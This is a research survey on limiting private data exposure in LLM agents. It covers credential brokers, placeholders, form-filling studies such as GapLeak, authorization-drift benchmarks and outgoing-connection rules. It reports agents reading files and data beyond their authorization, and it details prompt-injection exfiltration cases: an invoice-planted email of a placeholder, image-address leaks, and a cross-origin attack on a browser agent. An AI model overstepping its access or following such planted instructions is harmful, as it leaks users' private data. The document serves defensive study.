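In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested such a broker made by their own company, Corvic. A program in the sandbox could log in to GitHub, a site for storing code, without ever holding the key. They searched the sandbox's settings and files for the key, and sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. The key did not appear in any of these places, and all 16 checks had the expected result.

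The vendor's sixteen checks show that the design works, but they don't measure how well it resists attack. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, in which an approved site forwards a request elsewhere, or an approved site that an attacker controls. In EchoLeak, the data left through an approved service that fetched an outside address. One connection in Kenney and colleagues' test failed because the broker put the key in a header when the service expected it in the web address.

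A broker hides the key from the agent but doesn't protect the data that the key gives access to. An agent with GitHub access could still obey an injection by copying a private file into a public comment, and the broker would supply the login for both reading the file and posting the comment. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding their broker, on a scale up to 25. They judged that the risk from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

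Operators can restrict what the broker forwards. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare in which the broker permits only listed destinations and limits the number and size of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can then use the broker but can't take the keys and use them elsewhere. The size limit also slows bulk theft, although a password or a diagnosis fits in a very small request.

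### When a hijacked agent asks for the value back

In Rahman and Kim's experiment, the part of the agent that read the web page could not leak the token because it had never received it. A placeholder also hides a value such as an account number from the model, but the model can still choose where the runtime inserts the real number, so the number could still leak.

Suppose the expense assistant reads an invoice that contains a hidden instruction to email the company's account number to a given address for "verification". The assistant has seen only the placeholder [ACCOUNT_1], so it calls the email tool with that address and puts [ACCOUNT_1] in the body. The runtime finds a valid placeholder in a valid tool call, inserts the real number and sends the message to the attacker, even though the model never saw the number.

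SlotGuard's checks would not necessarily prevent this, because the email about the invoice uses a genuine placeholder in an ordinary way and the checks don't cover who will receive the value. Before restoring a path or a name, SlotGuard confirms that the placeholder exists in the session's table, has the expected type and points inside the permitted area. It rejected all 64 invalid requests that Xia and Park devised, such as invented placeholders and paths that lead outside the project folder. It also contained 23 of a separate set of 24 awkward inputs, missing a path to the administrator's login key.

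Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test of placeholders under injection, using an agent on banking and workplace-chat tasks in AgentDojo with 74 task-attack pairs. In every attack, the attacker planted text written as if it came from the user, telling the agent to send her data to the attacker. One version of their system restored values for any recipient, the other only for recipients named in the user's own request.

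| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 62.2% |
| Placeholders, restored for anyone | 68.9% | 56.8% |
| Placeholders, restored only for recipients the user named | 63.5% | 59.5% |

The results are in the expected order, but the differences could be due to chance. For the stricter version, the estimated change in attack success ranges from a 23-point fall to a 1.4-point rise. Ma and colleagues conclude that their system does not defend against this attack, because hiding data doesn't stop the model from following a planted instruction.

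The attack success rates probably overstate the loss of real data. Ma and colleagues say that an attacker who succeeds usually gets a placeholder instead of a real identifier. That benefit depends on the runtime restricting who can have values restored, since otherwise it would restore them for the attacker too. A separate count of the real values that reached the attacker would be more useful than the overall success rate.

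The stricter version points to a sensible rule for restoration. Let $h$ be a placeholder, $f$ the field of the tool call where the agent has put it, and $r$ the recipient. The runtime restores the value only if

$$\tau(h) \in T(f) \quad \text{and} \quad r \in R(h)$$

Here $\tau(h)$ is the type of the value, $T(f)$ is the set of types the field may contain, and $R(h)$ is the set of recipients entitled to the value. For [ACCOUNT_1], the only entitled recipient might be the company's bank, and the only suitable field might be the account box on a payment form. The email to the attacker then fails both conditions, because the body of an email is not an account box and the attacker is not the bank. A credential broker applies the simplest form of this rule by permitting one destination for each key.

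The attacker must have no influence over $R(h)$. The runtime can take the recipients from the user's request or from a policy that the company's staff wrote in advance, but not from an invoice or from the model's suggestions after it has read one. This is easy when the user writes "send the receipt to my accountant, Dana", but much harder when she writes "reply to everyone who asked about the invoice", because the attacker may be one of them.

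A type check can't distinguish two values of the same type. If the context contains both [ACCOUNT_1] and [ACCOUNT_2], an injection can make the agent use the wrong one in a payment. Type checks also work poorly on free-text fields, since a legitimate letter may need a name, an address and a case number. For such fields, the runtime could show the user the finished message, with the real values in it, before sending.

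A runtime would naturally restore the placeholders in the agent's final answer, because the user is entitled to see her data, but it should never restore those inside a link or image address. If an injection has put [ACCOUNT_1] in an image's web address and the runtime fills in the real number, the user's browser sends that number to the attacker when it loads the image, much as in EchoLeak.

These rules cover only values that have a placeholder. A prompt-injected agent can still send the attacker any name the detector missed and all the text around the placeholders. Information-flow control extends such rules to everything the agent reads.

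## What happens when the agent can fetch what was withheld?

Placeholders, short profiles and narrow searches keep private data out of the context window, but they achieve little if the agent can open the original files and load the data itself. *GapLeak*, a study of agents that fill in web forms, found that a website can get an agent to do this without injecting any instructions. This is the strongest objection to data minimization that only limits what goes into the prompt.

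### A form with one field too many

Suppose a user asks her agent to return a kettle. She gives it a summary with the item, the purchase date and the reason for the return, and leaves out her order history and payment details. The return form also requires an order number. The agent has access to her account, so it opens the order history to find it, and every purchase on that page enters its context. It may also try the address book and the billing page. Later, the form has optional boxes for a second contact and a summary of earlier support chats, with a note that these could save time. The agent has that material in its context by now, so it fills in the boxes.

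The attacker here is the website's operator, who controls the fields, help text and error messages. Any visitor can see these, and they contain no instructions for the agent to abandon the user's task.

Let $L$ be the sources the user provided, $H$ the more sensitive sources she withheld, and $g$ the missing value. The attack needs three conditions:

$$g \notin L, \qquad g \in H, \qquad \text{reachable scope} = L \cup H$$

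Giving the agent only $L$ leaves the reachable scope, and so the cap on losses, unchanged.

### The experiment

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada built websites and invented personal records for four tasks: applying for a job, returning a purchase, booking travel and completing a medical intake form. They tested three agent frameworks (BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) with six main models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, and ran each available combination ten times per condition. Each website had a neutral version and a manipulated version with added notes that encouraged the agent to share more.

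The agent worked under five access conditions and could open the ordinary files in all of them. In one condition, it received nothing else. In two others, it also received a summary, which was either complete or missing one required value. In the last two, it received the incomplete summary and a second document, which either advised it to avoid sensitive files or set explicit rules about which sources it could use and which fields it could submit.

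When the summary was incomplete and the site was manipulated, unauthorized disclosure averaged about 37% across the three frameworks. This figure measures the severity of disclosure in completed tasks, not the chance of a leak. It reflects how many kinds of sensitive data the agent submitted about the user, how sensitive they were, and how many details it disclosed about other people. According to the paper, supplying the missing value cut disclosure by more than half.

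The paper also gives the share of runs that completed the task and the share that completed it without any unauthorized disclosure. The last two columns of this table follow from those figures.

| What the agent received | Completed | Completed without a leak | Completed with a leak | Leaks among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files, neutral site | 62.0% | 29.7% | 32.3% | 52% |
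| Complete summary, manipulated site | 59.1% | 31.1% | 28.0% | 47% |
| Incomplete summary, manipulated site | 41.1% | 10.3% | 30.8% | 75% |
| The same, plus privacy advice | 38.3% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 46% |
| The same, plus explicit rules | 29.8% | 23.3% | 6.5% | 22% |

When a value was missing, completed runs were much more likely to contain a leak. But the share of all runs that completed the task and leaked rose only from 28.0% to 30.8%, because the missing value mostly turned successes without leaks into failures. These totals make the missing value look less dominant as a cause, but they don't refute the paper's claim that it is the main one, since they leave out leaks in failed runs and don't show how much each leak contained.

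The explicit rules also worked better than the paper suggests. It reports that under those rules task success fell to 30%, and 77% of completed tasks still involved disclosure. The 77% appears to be a mistake. It is the share of all runs left after excluding the 23.3% that succeeded without a leak, so it includes every run that never completed the task. Among completed runs, about 22% leaked.

Task success fell partly because of the scoring. Under the rules, the agent had to leave a field blank if the permitted sources didn't contain the value, but the researchers counted a blank required field as a failure. An agent that obeyed the rules would therefore often fail.

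In the medical task, the explicit rules eliminated disclosure, but agents still opened many of the sensitive records. That is good enough against a form that requests unnecessary information, but the records are now in the context, where a later injection could target them.

### Where the pattern broke

In the job application, the missing value was an email address. Claude Haiku 4.5 and both Gemini models invented a plausible address in every BrowserUse run. They disclosed nothing sensitive but failed the task because the address was wrong. The researchers suggest that the type of field matters, since an email address has a predictable format, while an order number or insurance ID is harder to guess.

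In travel booking, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. They followed the site's notes, opened more files, and entered payment information and other people's contact details. When a value was missing, they focused on the required fields and left the optional ones blank. A complete summary is therefore no defense against a manipulative site, and the site's operator can also add a field that the user didn't foresee.

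The return task probably overstates the harm, because if the retailer runs the form, it already has the customer's order history. The job application is a better example, since a prospective employer normally doesn't have the names of an applicant's current clients.

### Checking the form before submission

The paper proposes a check that runs just before the agent submits the form. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compares each field with the user's summary and clears any optional field that contains information from elsewhere. In tests with three models on BrowserUse, the check cut the disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% for the user's own data and from 43.9% to 1.4% for other people's. Task success stayed at 65% because the check never changes a required field.

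That exemption is also its main weakness. GPT 5.4 put the applicant's employer and job title, which the summary had omitted, in a required box about professional experience, and the check let them through. In the tests, the researchers gave the checking model a fixed list of required fields, but they suggest reading the list from the web page in practice. A malicious website operator could then mark every box as required. A safer runtime would take the list from a source the operator can't change, such as a policy for that kind of task.

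The check also comes late, because a web page can record text as the agent types it, before the agent presses submit. Clearing a field doesn't remove the data from the agent's context, so the data could still leave by another route. Other defenses therefore track data from the moment the agent reads it.

### Instructed and enforced limits

*GapLeak* is evidence against minimization by instruction, but it does not test access limits enforced by software. In the main condition, the prompt only told the agent to "start with" the summary and didn't forbid it to open anything else. The explicit rules were only text in another document, and the agent could still open every file.

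Other studies find that agents take more than they need even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. For example, an agent with all the details it needed to draft an email could also search a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of runs and five Qwen models in 43% to 61%, most often by reading data they had no permission to use. Yet in 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping. Every task contained a tempting shortcut, so the rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

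Newer models also read data without authorization. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks based on real incidents. The agents exceeded the user's authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, counting unauthorized actions as well as unauthorized reading. In one run, the user asked for a quarterly target figure from the agent's workspace, and Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

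Precise instructions can greatly reduce unnecessary tool calls. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *OverAct* on requests such as checking a bank balance, where each tool opened a different kind of private data. Without guidance, the models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. When the prompt listed exactly the tools the request needed, the average number of calls fell to about the minimum, and the models still made 95% of the necessary ones. But when the list contained extra tools, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. An operator who enforces a loose limit should therefore expect the agent to load much of what the limit permits.

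Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared limits written in a prompt with limits enforced by software, using 200 requests designed to make an agent choose a forbidden tool. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, three models still chose a forbidden tool in 4.0% to 37.0% of cases. When software outside the model removed the forbidden tools from the list and blocked any call to them, the rate was zero by design. Two of the models were small and the third was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Uppala made them choose a tool every time, so current models would probably break the written rule less often. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" prompts and recommends against them wherever ordinary software can enforce the same policy.

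### How an injector could use the same reach

If an agent can fetch data that was withheld from its context, an attacker who can plant instructions can tell the agent to open the order history and paste its contents into the form.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading a page on another, a rule called the same-origin policy, but a browser agent that can read both pages can carry data between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026 and demonstrated a full attack on ChatGPT Atlas. A malicious page embedded a page from another site. When the user asked for a summary, planted text made the agent include the embedded page and type the summary into a form that submitted itself to the attacker. The attack works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to embed its pages.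 Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents the access this attack needs.

The injector could also present the data he wants as a missing part of the task, as the website operator did, and as Rahman and Kim did when they disguised a token as a "signature". In matched pairs of tasks, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. Their injections weren't necessarily the best an attacker could write, but the result suggests a request that looks like normal work can be more effective than an open command.

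### Closing the sources

Revoking access to $H$ is the only reply that lowers the cap on losses against both the website operator and the injector.

Google has designed such a limit for Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a component that decides which sites are relevant to the user's task. The browser doesn't pass content from other sites to the model. The component never reads web pages, so text on a page can't directly cause it to add a site. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. The first version had a single list of sites where the agent could read, click and type. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests about two months after Google published this design.

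Limiting an agent's access by site is too coarse when one account holds both the order number and the payment details. OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf, has the same problem. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticizes its permissions for covering a type of operation rather than the particular records a task involves. Permission to read orders, for example, would usually cover all of them.

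Software can try to choose narrower permissions for each task, but it sometimes withholds permissions the task needs and grants others it doesn't. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small model to predict which of 15 permissions an office task requires, so that a service outside the agent could issue only those. In 21 of 100 test tasks, the agent would have lacked at least one permission it needed. Of the unnecessary permissions granted, 58% were for reading data in databases, email and an internal wiki. Noyan also warns that an attacker who can influence the task description can get the agent more permissions.

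When the sources are closed, an agent may invent the value it can't look up. Some models invented an address in the job application even though they could have found the real one. Uppala also gave models requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the forbidden tools hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B refrained in only 29% and usually tried a tool that couldn't do the job.

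### Asking the user or leaving the field blank

The user can often supply the missing value. *Fara-1.5* (2026) shows an agent filling in a feedback form that requires a comment the user never gave. The agent asks her what to write, enters her answer word for word and submits the form. AirGapAgent similarly passes unexpected requests to the user, who can release a single field.

Agents that consult the user seem to overstep less. Zhang, Li and colleagues found unauthorized behavior in 14.0% of runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of runs where it did not. This is a correlation, and more cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. Their simulated user also refused every proposal that exceeded the authorization, while a busy person might approve some.

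Most agents rarely ask about missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents serving different kinds of users, including on information tasks where the user had left out a requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of those tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned something the user had omitted and 53% something the user had already stated.

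Frequent questions also wear users out. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, but a user who is used to approving them might let an agent open her whole order history. *GapLeak* adds that asking for approval just before submission is too late, because the agent has already read the files and the form looks complete.

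The wording of the agent's question therefore matters. If it asks "May I open your order history?", the user may quickly say yes and load every purchase into the context. Asking "What is your order number?" adds only one value, though the user may have to look it up. The runtime could save her that effort by showing her which site will receive the number and, once she approves, having ordinary code fetch only that value. Either way, the agent never needs access to the order history.

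Leaving a field blank is the best default when the field is optional. The user loses little, and the runtime can enforce it by clearing anything that didn't come from her summary or her answers. A blank required field usually stops the task. In travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 responded to the privacy instructions by entering placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields, and their success rate fell to zero. Unlike a disclosure, a failed form can be fixed, because the user can finish it later.

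An invented value can be worse than a blank one. For example, if a job application contains a made-up email address, the employer's reply may go to a stranger. The submission check in *GapLeak* wouldn't catch this, because it treats every required field as authorized. If the check covered required fields too, the runtime could hold the form and ask the user about any value that didn't come from her or her summary.

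## How much task performance does data minimization cost?

How much performance data minimization sacrifices depends on how much private data the task needs, and many chatbot requests need very little. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured the minimum private data needed for 533 messages and nine models. The paper focused on what users reveal to the company that runs the model. Its tests involved no tools or injected instructions, but two other models acted as attackers and tried to recover the hidden values from the text.

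### Searching for the least disclosure

Let $x$ be a user's message that contains $n$ sensitive items, such as names, places or diagnoses. Software can keep each item, generalize it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or remove it, leaving only a label such as [GEOLOCATION]. Let $a$ be the list of choices for all the items, and $x_a$ the message that results. The aim is to find

$$\max_{a} \mathrm{Priv}(x_a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Util}\big(R(F(x_a))\big) \ge \gamma$$

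Here $F$ is the model that answers, $R$ puts the original values back into its answer, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable quality. The formula picks the most private version among those that still get a good enough answer, rather than trading quality for privacy.

For open-ended requests, an answer to the minimized message passed if GPT-4o judged that it covered all the key points of the model's answer to the full message. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right option in all five attempts. A small model trained for the purpose judged which of two versions of a message was more private. It agreed with human raters on 71% of pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where the raters largely agreed with each other.

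Suppose a student writes, "I study at CMU in Pittsburgh. Which museums should I see this weekend?" The search first tries removing and generalizing each item separately. If the answer fails in both cases, the search freezes the item and always keeps it. Here it freezes neither "CMU" nor "Pittsburgh", because each reveals the city without the other.

The search then tries the most private version, with both items removed, and the answer fails because the city is missing. It then loosens one item by one step at a time, always testing the most private untried version next. Replacing CMU with "a prestigious American university" doesn't help, nor does replacing Pittsburgh with "a city in the U.S.", nor does doing both. The fifth version, which keeps Pittsburgh and removes CMU, passes, and the search stops.

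The number of possible versions grows from nine with two items to 59,049 with ten, so freezing items early saves a lot of computation. The search also requires either the correct answer or the model's answer to the full message. It can therefore measure the minimum, but a user couldn't run it to protect a message before sending it.

### How much each model could do without

Zhou and colleagues used 315 real chatbot messages and 218 medical and legal exam questions. The table gives the share of sensitive items that the search kept, generalized or removed.

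| Model | Chats: kept | Chats: generalized | Chats: removed | Exams: kept | Exams: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 8.6% | 85.7% | 1.1% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.6% | 9.9% | 82.6% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.5% | 10.0% | 79.6% | 6.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 10.6% | 77.5% | 10.4% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 12.2% | 12.5% | 75.3% | 1.9% | 96.4% |
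| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 0.9% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 12.0% | 69.9% | 3.7% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 22.2% | 17.4% | 60.4% | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 69.7% | 11.0% | 19.3% | 56.2% | 32.1% |

Stronger models generally tolerated more removal, but nobody has established why. A likely reason is that a strong model can infer what it needs from the rest of the message and isn't confused by a label in the middle of a sentence, while almost any change can disrupt a very small model. But EXAONE tolerated less removal than a Qwen model less than a quarter of its size, so size doesn't fully explain the difference.

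The exam results are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-4.1 still answered the medical questions correctly after the search had removed 97% of the items labeled as health information. The remaining text and the answer options may have been enough, but Zhou and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model had seen the questions in training, which wouldn't be true of a real patient's question.

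Models were poor at predicting the minimum. When asked to choose an action for each of the 402 items in the legal questions, GPT-4.1 proposed removing none, although the search had removed 401. GPT-5 proposed removing 87% of the items. In one of the two sets of real chats, however, it proposed removing only 12%, generalizing 61%, and keeping the rest. Most errors disclosed too much, though some predictions removed so much that the answer failed. A noticeable share of predictions, especially for the real chats, hid more than the search had and still passed, so the search doesn't always find the true minimum.

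A minimizer like AirGapAgent's has to make this kind of prediction because it selects the data before anyone has seen an answer. Generalizing too often also makes it easier for attackers to recover data. The two attacking models recovered 5.6% to 14.9% of generalized items, depending on the dataset, and 2.7% to 7.7% of removed ones.

### AgentDAM

An agent that fills in forms and writes posts may need more data than a chatbot does. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova et al., 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-style forum and GitLab. Each task came with a chat, email thread or set of notes that mixed useful facts with private ones. Data counted as necessary only if the task required it. For example, an agent writing a post about the user's religious beliefs may mention them, but one requesting a refund for a broken grill shouldn't mention the church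 fundraiser that the grill was for.

Human annotators listed private facts that each task didn't need, and GPT-4o checked whether the agent typed any of these facts. There was no attacker, so the test measured over-sharing. The defense was a longer prompt that told the agent to use as little data as possible, gave examples of sensitive data, and demonstrated the reasoning.

| Agent's model | Leaked, ordinary prompt | Leaked, privacy prompt | Completed, ordinary prompt | Completed, privacy prompt |
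|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The privacy prompt lowered leakage for every model and reduced task success by 1.6 to 5.7 points, mostly because agents refused harmless tasks such as commenting on a post. But it left all the private facts in the context, where an injection could still access them.

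Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried shrinking the context by having GPT-4o filter unneeded facts out of the document before the agent read it. For the GPT-4o agent, this lowered leakage from 36.2% to 14.2% and task success from 45.5% to 42.7%. They considered the result unsatisfactory, and the prompt worked better against over-sharing, but the filter should be more useful against an attacker who injects instructions. The agent also completed three more tasks with the filter than with the prompt, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

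These scores are out of date, since no agent in the table completed half its tasks. In *Guardian Agent Flow*, Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues (2026) adapted 222 of the tasks so that an agent proposes the text for a form without operating the site. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B leaked in 18.6% of tasks with an ordinary prompt and 12.6% with AgentDAM's privacy prompt, and it completed 77.0% with either prompt. The privacy prompt therefore doesn't seem to reduce a newer model's task completion on this easier version.

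The strongest recent models still over-share. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks that could be completed without revealing any protected fact. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% or 43.6% of tasks, depending on the software around it, and GPT-6 Astra in 36.9% or 45.0%. Both completed 95% to 97% of the tasks. The leak rates are high partly because the study kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, so these rates can't be compared with AgentDAM's. But the results show that a model can be very good at finishing a task and still bad at judging what information the task needs.

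### What the costs consist of

The most visible loss is a task that fails because the agent lacks information it needs. In 2024, AirGapAgent's minimizer lowered Gemini Ultra's utility by about ten points, and generic redaction made nearly every task fail in the SlotGuard tests. In *GapLeak*, instructions to use less data reduced disclosure only partly and lowered task success. Yang and colleagues tested an adaptation of AirGapAgent on 453 cases from PrivacyLens, again with an over-sharing agent and no attacker. Leakage fell from 35.0% to 19.7%, but the share of helpful actions fell from 86.0% to 73.4%. The share of actions that were both helpful and free of leaks rose only slightly, from 52.0% to 54.7%.

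Much of this loss comes from removing the wrong things. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) used a filter model to redact the agent's drafts. The filter didn't know the task, and it deleted facts the recipient needed. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of outputs with all the required facts fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Prompts that told the agent to consider the task or the recipient cut leakage about as much and raised that share by 16 to 23 points. One of the three models, GPT-5.4, had refused 42% of the tasks under the ordinary prompt, so it had plenty of room to improve.

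An agent that lacks a fact may also guess. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) warns that overly restrictive defenses replace unsafe tool use with lost utility and "hallucinated fallbacks", meaning invented answers. If an agent can't see a patient's allergies and writes "none known" on a clinic's form, nobody has a reason to check that answer.

Minimization also takes time. Yang and colleagues' system uses several model calls to check each request, and rewrite it if necessary, before it leaves the agent. On a dedicated server, the median delay was 2.7 seconds, and one request in twenty was delayed by more than 7.3 seconds. With eight requests at once, those figures rose to 4.9 and 12.5 seconds. Such delays hardly matter for an expense report that takes minutes, but they would be irritating in a live conversation.

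Questions to the user also take time, because work stops until she answers. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, ran GPT-5 on 50 hotel-expense tasks with nobody available to answer. It completed 8.0% of them, often failing because it stopped to ask a question, compared with 71.0% when a second model played the user. The questions were unrelated to withheld data, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't stall in the same way, but a minimizer that makes an agent ask more questions also makes it stop more often. Few studies measure this burden on the user. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend measuring it alongside leakage and utility, and find that few evaluations cover more than two or three of the dimensions they list.

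The loss of personalization is the hardest effect of data minimization to measure. If a user asks for a week of dinner recipes, a model that doesn't know she is cooking for a toddler can still produce seven good recipes. Zhou and colleagues' test would probably pass that answer because it covers everything she asked for, so their figures may overstate how much information a model can lose before the user notices. Goel and Gurevych had a model compare the helpfulness of outputs with and without their privacy prompts. The strictest prompt, which allowed only the fields the task directly required, made the outputs somewhat less rich.

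### Does a shorter context make an agent more accurate?

Minimization can also improve performance, because irrelevant text distracts models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small models solved fewer problems when unrelated essays separated the evidence from the question, even though they could still quote the evidence almost perfectly at moderate lengths. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

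Lodha and colleagues found a large benefit in a working accounting system, where every tool call returned hundreds or thousands of tokens of form data. To succeed, GPT-5 had to split a hotel bill into items that added up exactly to the total.

| What stayed in the context | Tasks completed | Tokens used | Time for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 hours |
| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 hours |
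| Last five tool calls and a summary of earlier ones | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 hours |

Coding agents benefit too. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) describes a method for removing irrelevant tool output that raised one model's success rate on a standard set of programming problems by 3.8%. *SHarP* (2026) describes removing unneeded tools and instructions. This cut token use by 74% in one shopping task with no loss of accuracy, but in another case it removed the tool the agent used to submit its answer, so the agent couldn't finish normally.

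In other studies, however, models did worse with less context. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine older models sequences of dependent steps, such as updating account balances. When the models saw only a shortened history, their success fell faster as tasks grew longer. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did better with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one, by 5.8 points after two hours of work and 4.4 points after twelve. It had the same files and notes in both cases.

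These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what is removed from the context. Old form data and unrelated essays interfere with the task, but an agent that loses its own intermediate results has to reconstruct them or guess. In Lodha and colleagues' experiment, adding a short summary of the discarded steps contributed more to the improvement than discarding them did.

None of these studies measured leakage, and a shorter context isn't necessarily safer. The summaries in the expense test recorded the data the agent had entered, so a card number could have survived in them. A password takes up only a few tokens, so removing it won't make the model more accurate. An operator is most likely to gain both privacy and accuracy by leaving out whole documents that the task doesn't need.

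### What an average score hides

Suppose an agent completes 95% of its tasks, and 2% of tasks require the user's date of birth. If $u$ is the success rate with full data and $q$ is the share of tasks that need the field, withholding it lowers the average to

$$(1-q)\,u = 0.98 \times 95\% = 93.1\%$$

Every task that needed the date of birth now fails, although overall performance drops by only 1.9 points. These failures repeatedly affect the same people, such as a user whose agent mainly deals with pharmacies. A benchmark of 200 tasks would contain about four that needed the field, too few to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation between runs.

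Zharmagambetov and colleagues report a milder case. The privacy prompt lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall success rate by four percentage points, from 86 completed tasks to 76. Although the numbers are small, the prompt halved the number of completed forum tasks, from 12 to 6, while completed shopping tasks fell only from 53 to 51.

The scoring rule can also hide failures. In its main results, *PrivacyFlow* (2026) counts a sequence of steps as a pass if it avoids every privacy failure and its utility averages at least 0.5. An agent that did half the steps perfectly and failed the other half would pass. The paper also reports results for stricter thresholds, up to perfect utility, which make such failures visible.

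Reporting success separately for the tasks that need each withheld field would show operators where a restriction lowers performance and where they could relax it. For example, if 2% of tasks need a date of birth and the staff who write the policy can identify them, the runtime can release it for those tasks alone. An attacker who hijacks any other task still won't find it.

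## What protects the data that the agent has to see?

An agent that books a flu shot has to give the pharmacy the user's date of birth. The runtime can keep that date out of every other task. During the booking, though, the agent holds the date or a placeholder for it, and an injection can target it, so protecting the date depends on controlling where the agent can send it.

Models alone protect this data poorly. An agent may be allowed to read a value but not to send it anywhere, and Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether models follow that restriction. They gave five DeepSeek and Claude configurations an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer through a tool call. A memo of the kind an attacker could plant claimed, with varying force, that the offer required these details. The models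 put protected details into the call in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, depending on the model, and a leaking call contained 3.25 of the four details on average. Under the strictest written privacy policy, the two DeepSeek configurations leaked nothing, but the three Claude configurations leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

The rates are rough because each model had only 24 sessions. Dong and colleagues also recorded the calls without executing them, so they measured what models try to send. But if a model that leaks tends to send most of what it holds, minimization limits how much data it can leak, and a control outside the model is needed to stop the remaining data from getting out.

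### Limits on outgoing connections

The most direct protection is to restrict whom the agent can write to and which web addresses it can open. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives an example of each. An email assistant sends new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant opens only web addresses that a trusted source returned. It can't open addresses it composed itself, because a hijacked agent could put stolen data in them.

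These limits fail if an attacker can receive data through an approved destination, as in EchoLeak. Approving a site where anyone can open an account, such as a document-sharing site, is also risky unless the runtime checks which account the data goes to.

Outgoing limits also can't stop an approved recipient from asking for too much. The pharmacy's form might have a field for the user's employer, and the agent may fill it in. An agent that has only the user's name and date of birth, and can't fetch more, can't disclose the employer.

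### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta combines such limits into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the operator needs another reliable check. The rule draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but property C is broader than his third condition because it includes actions such as deleting a folder.

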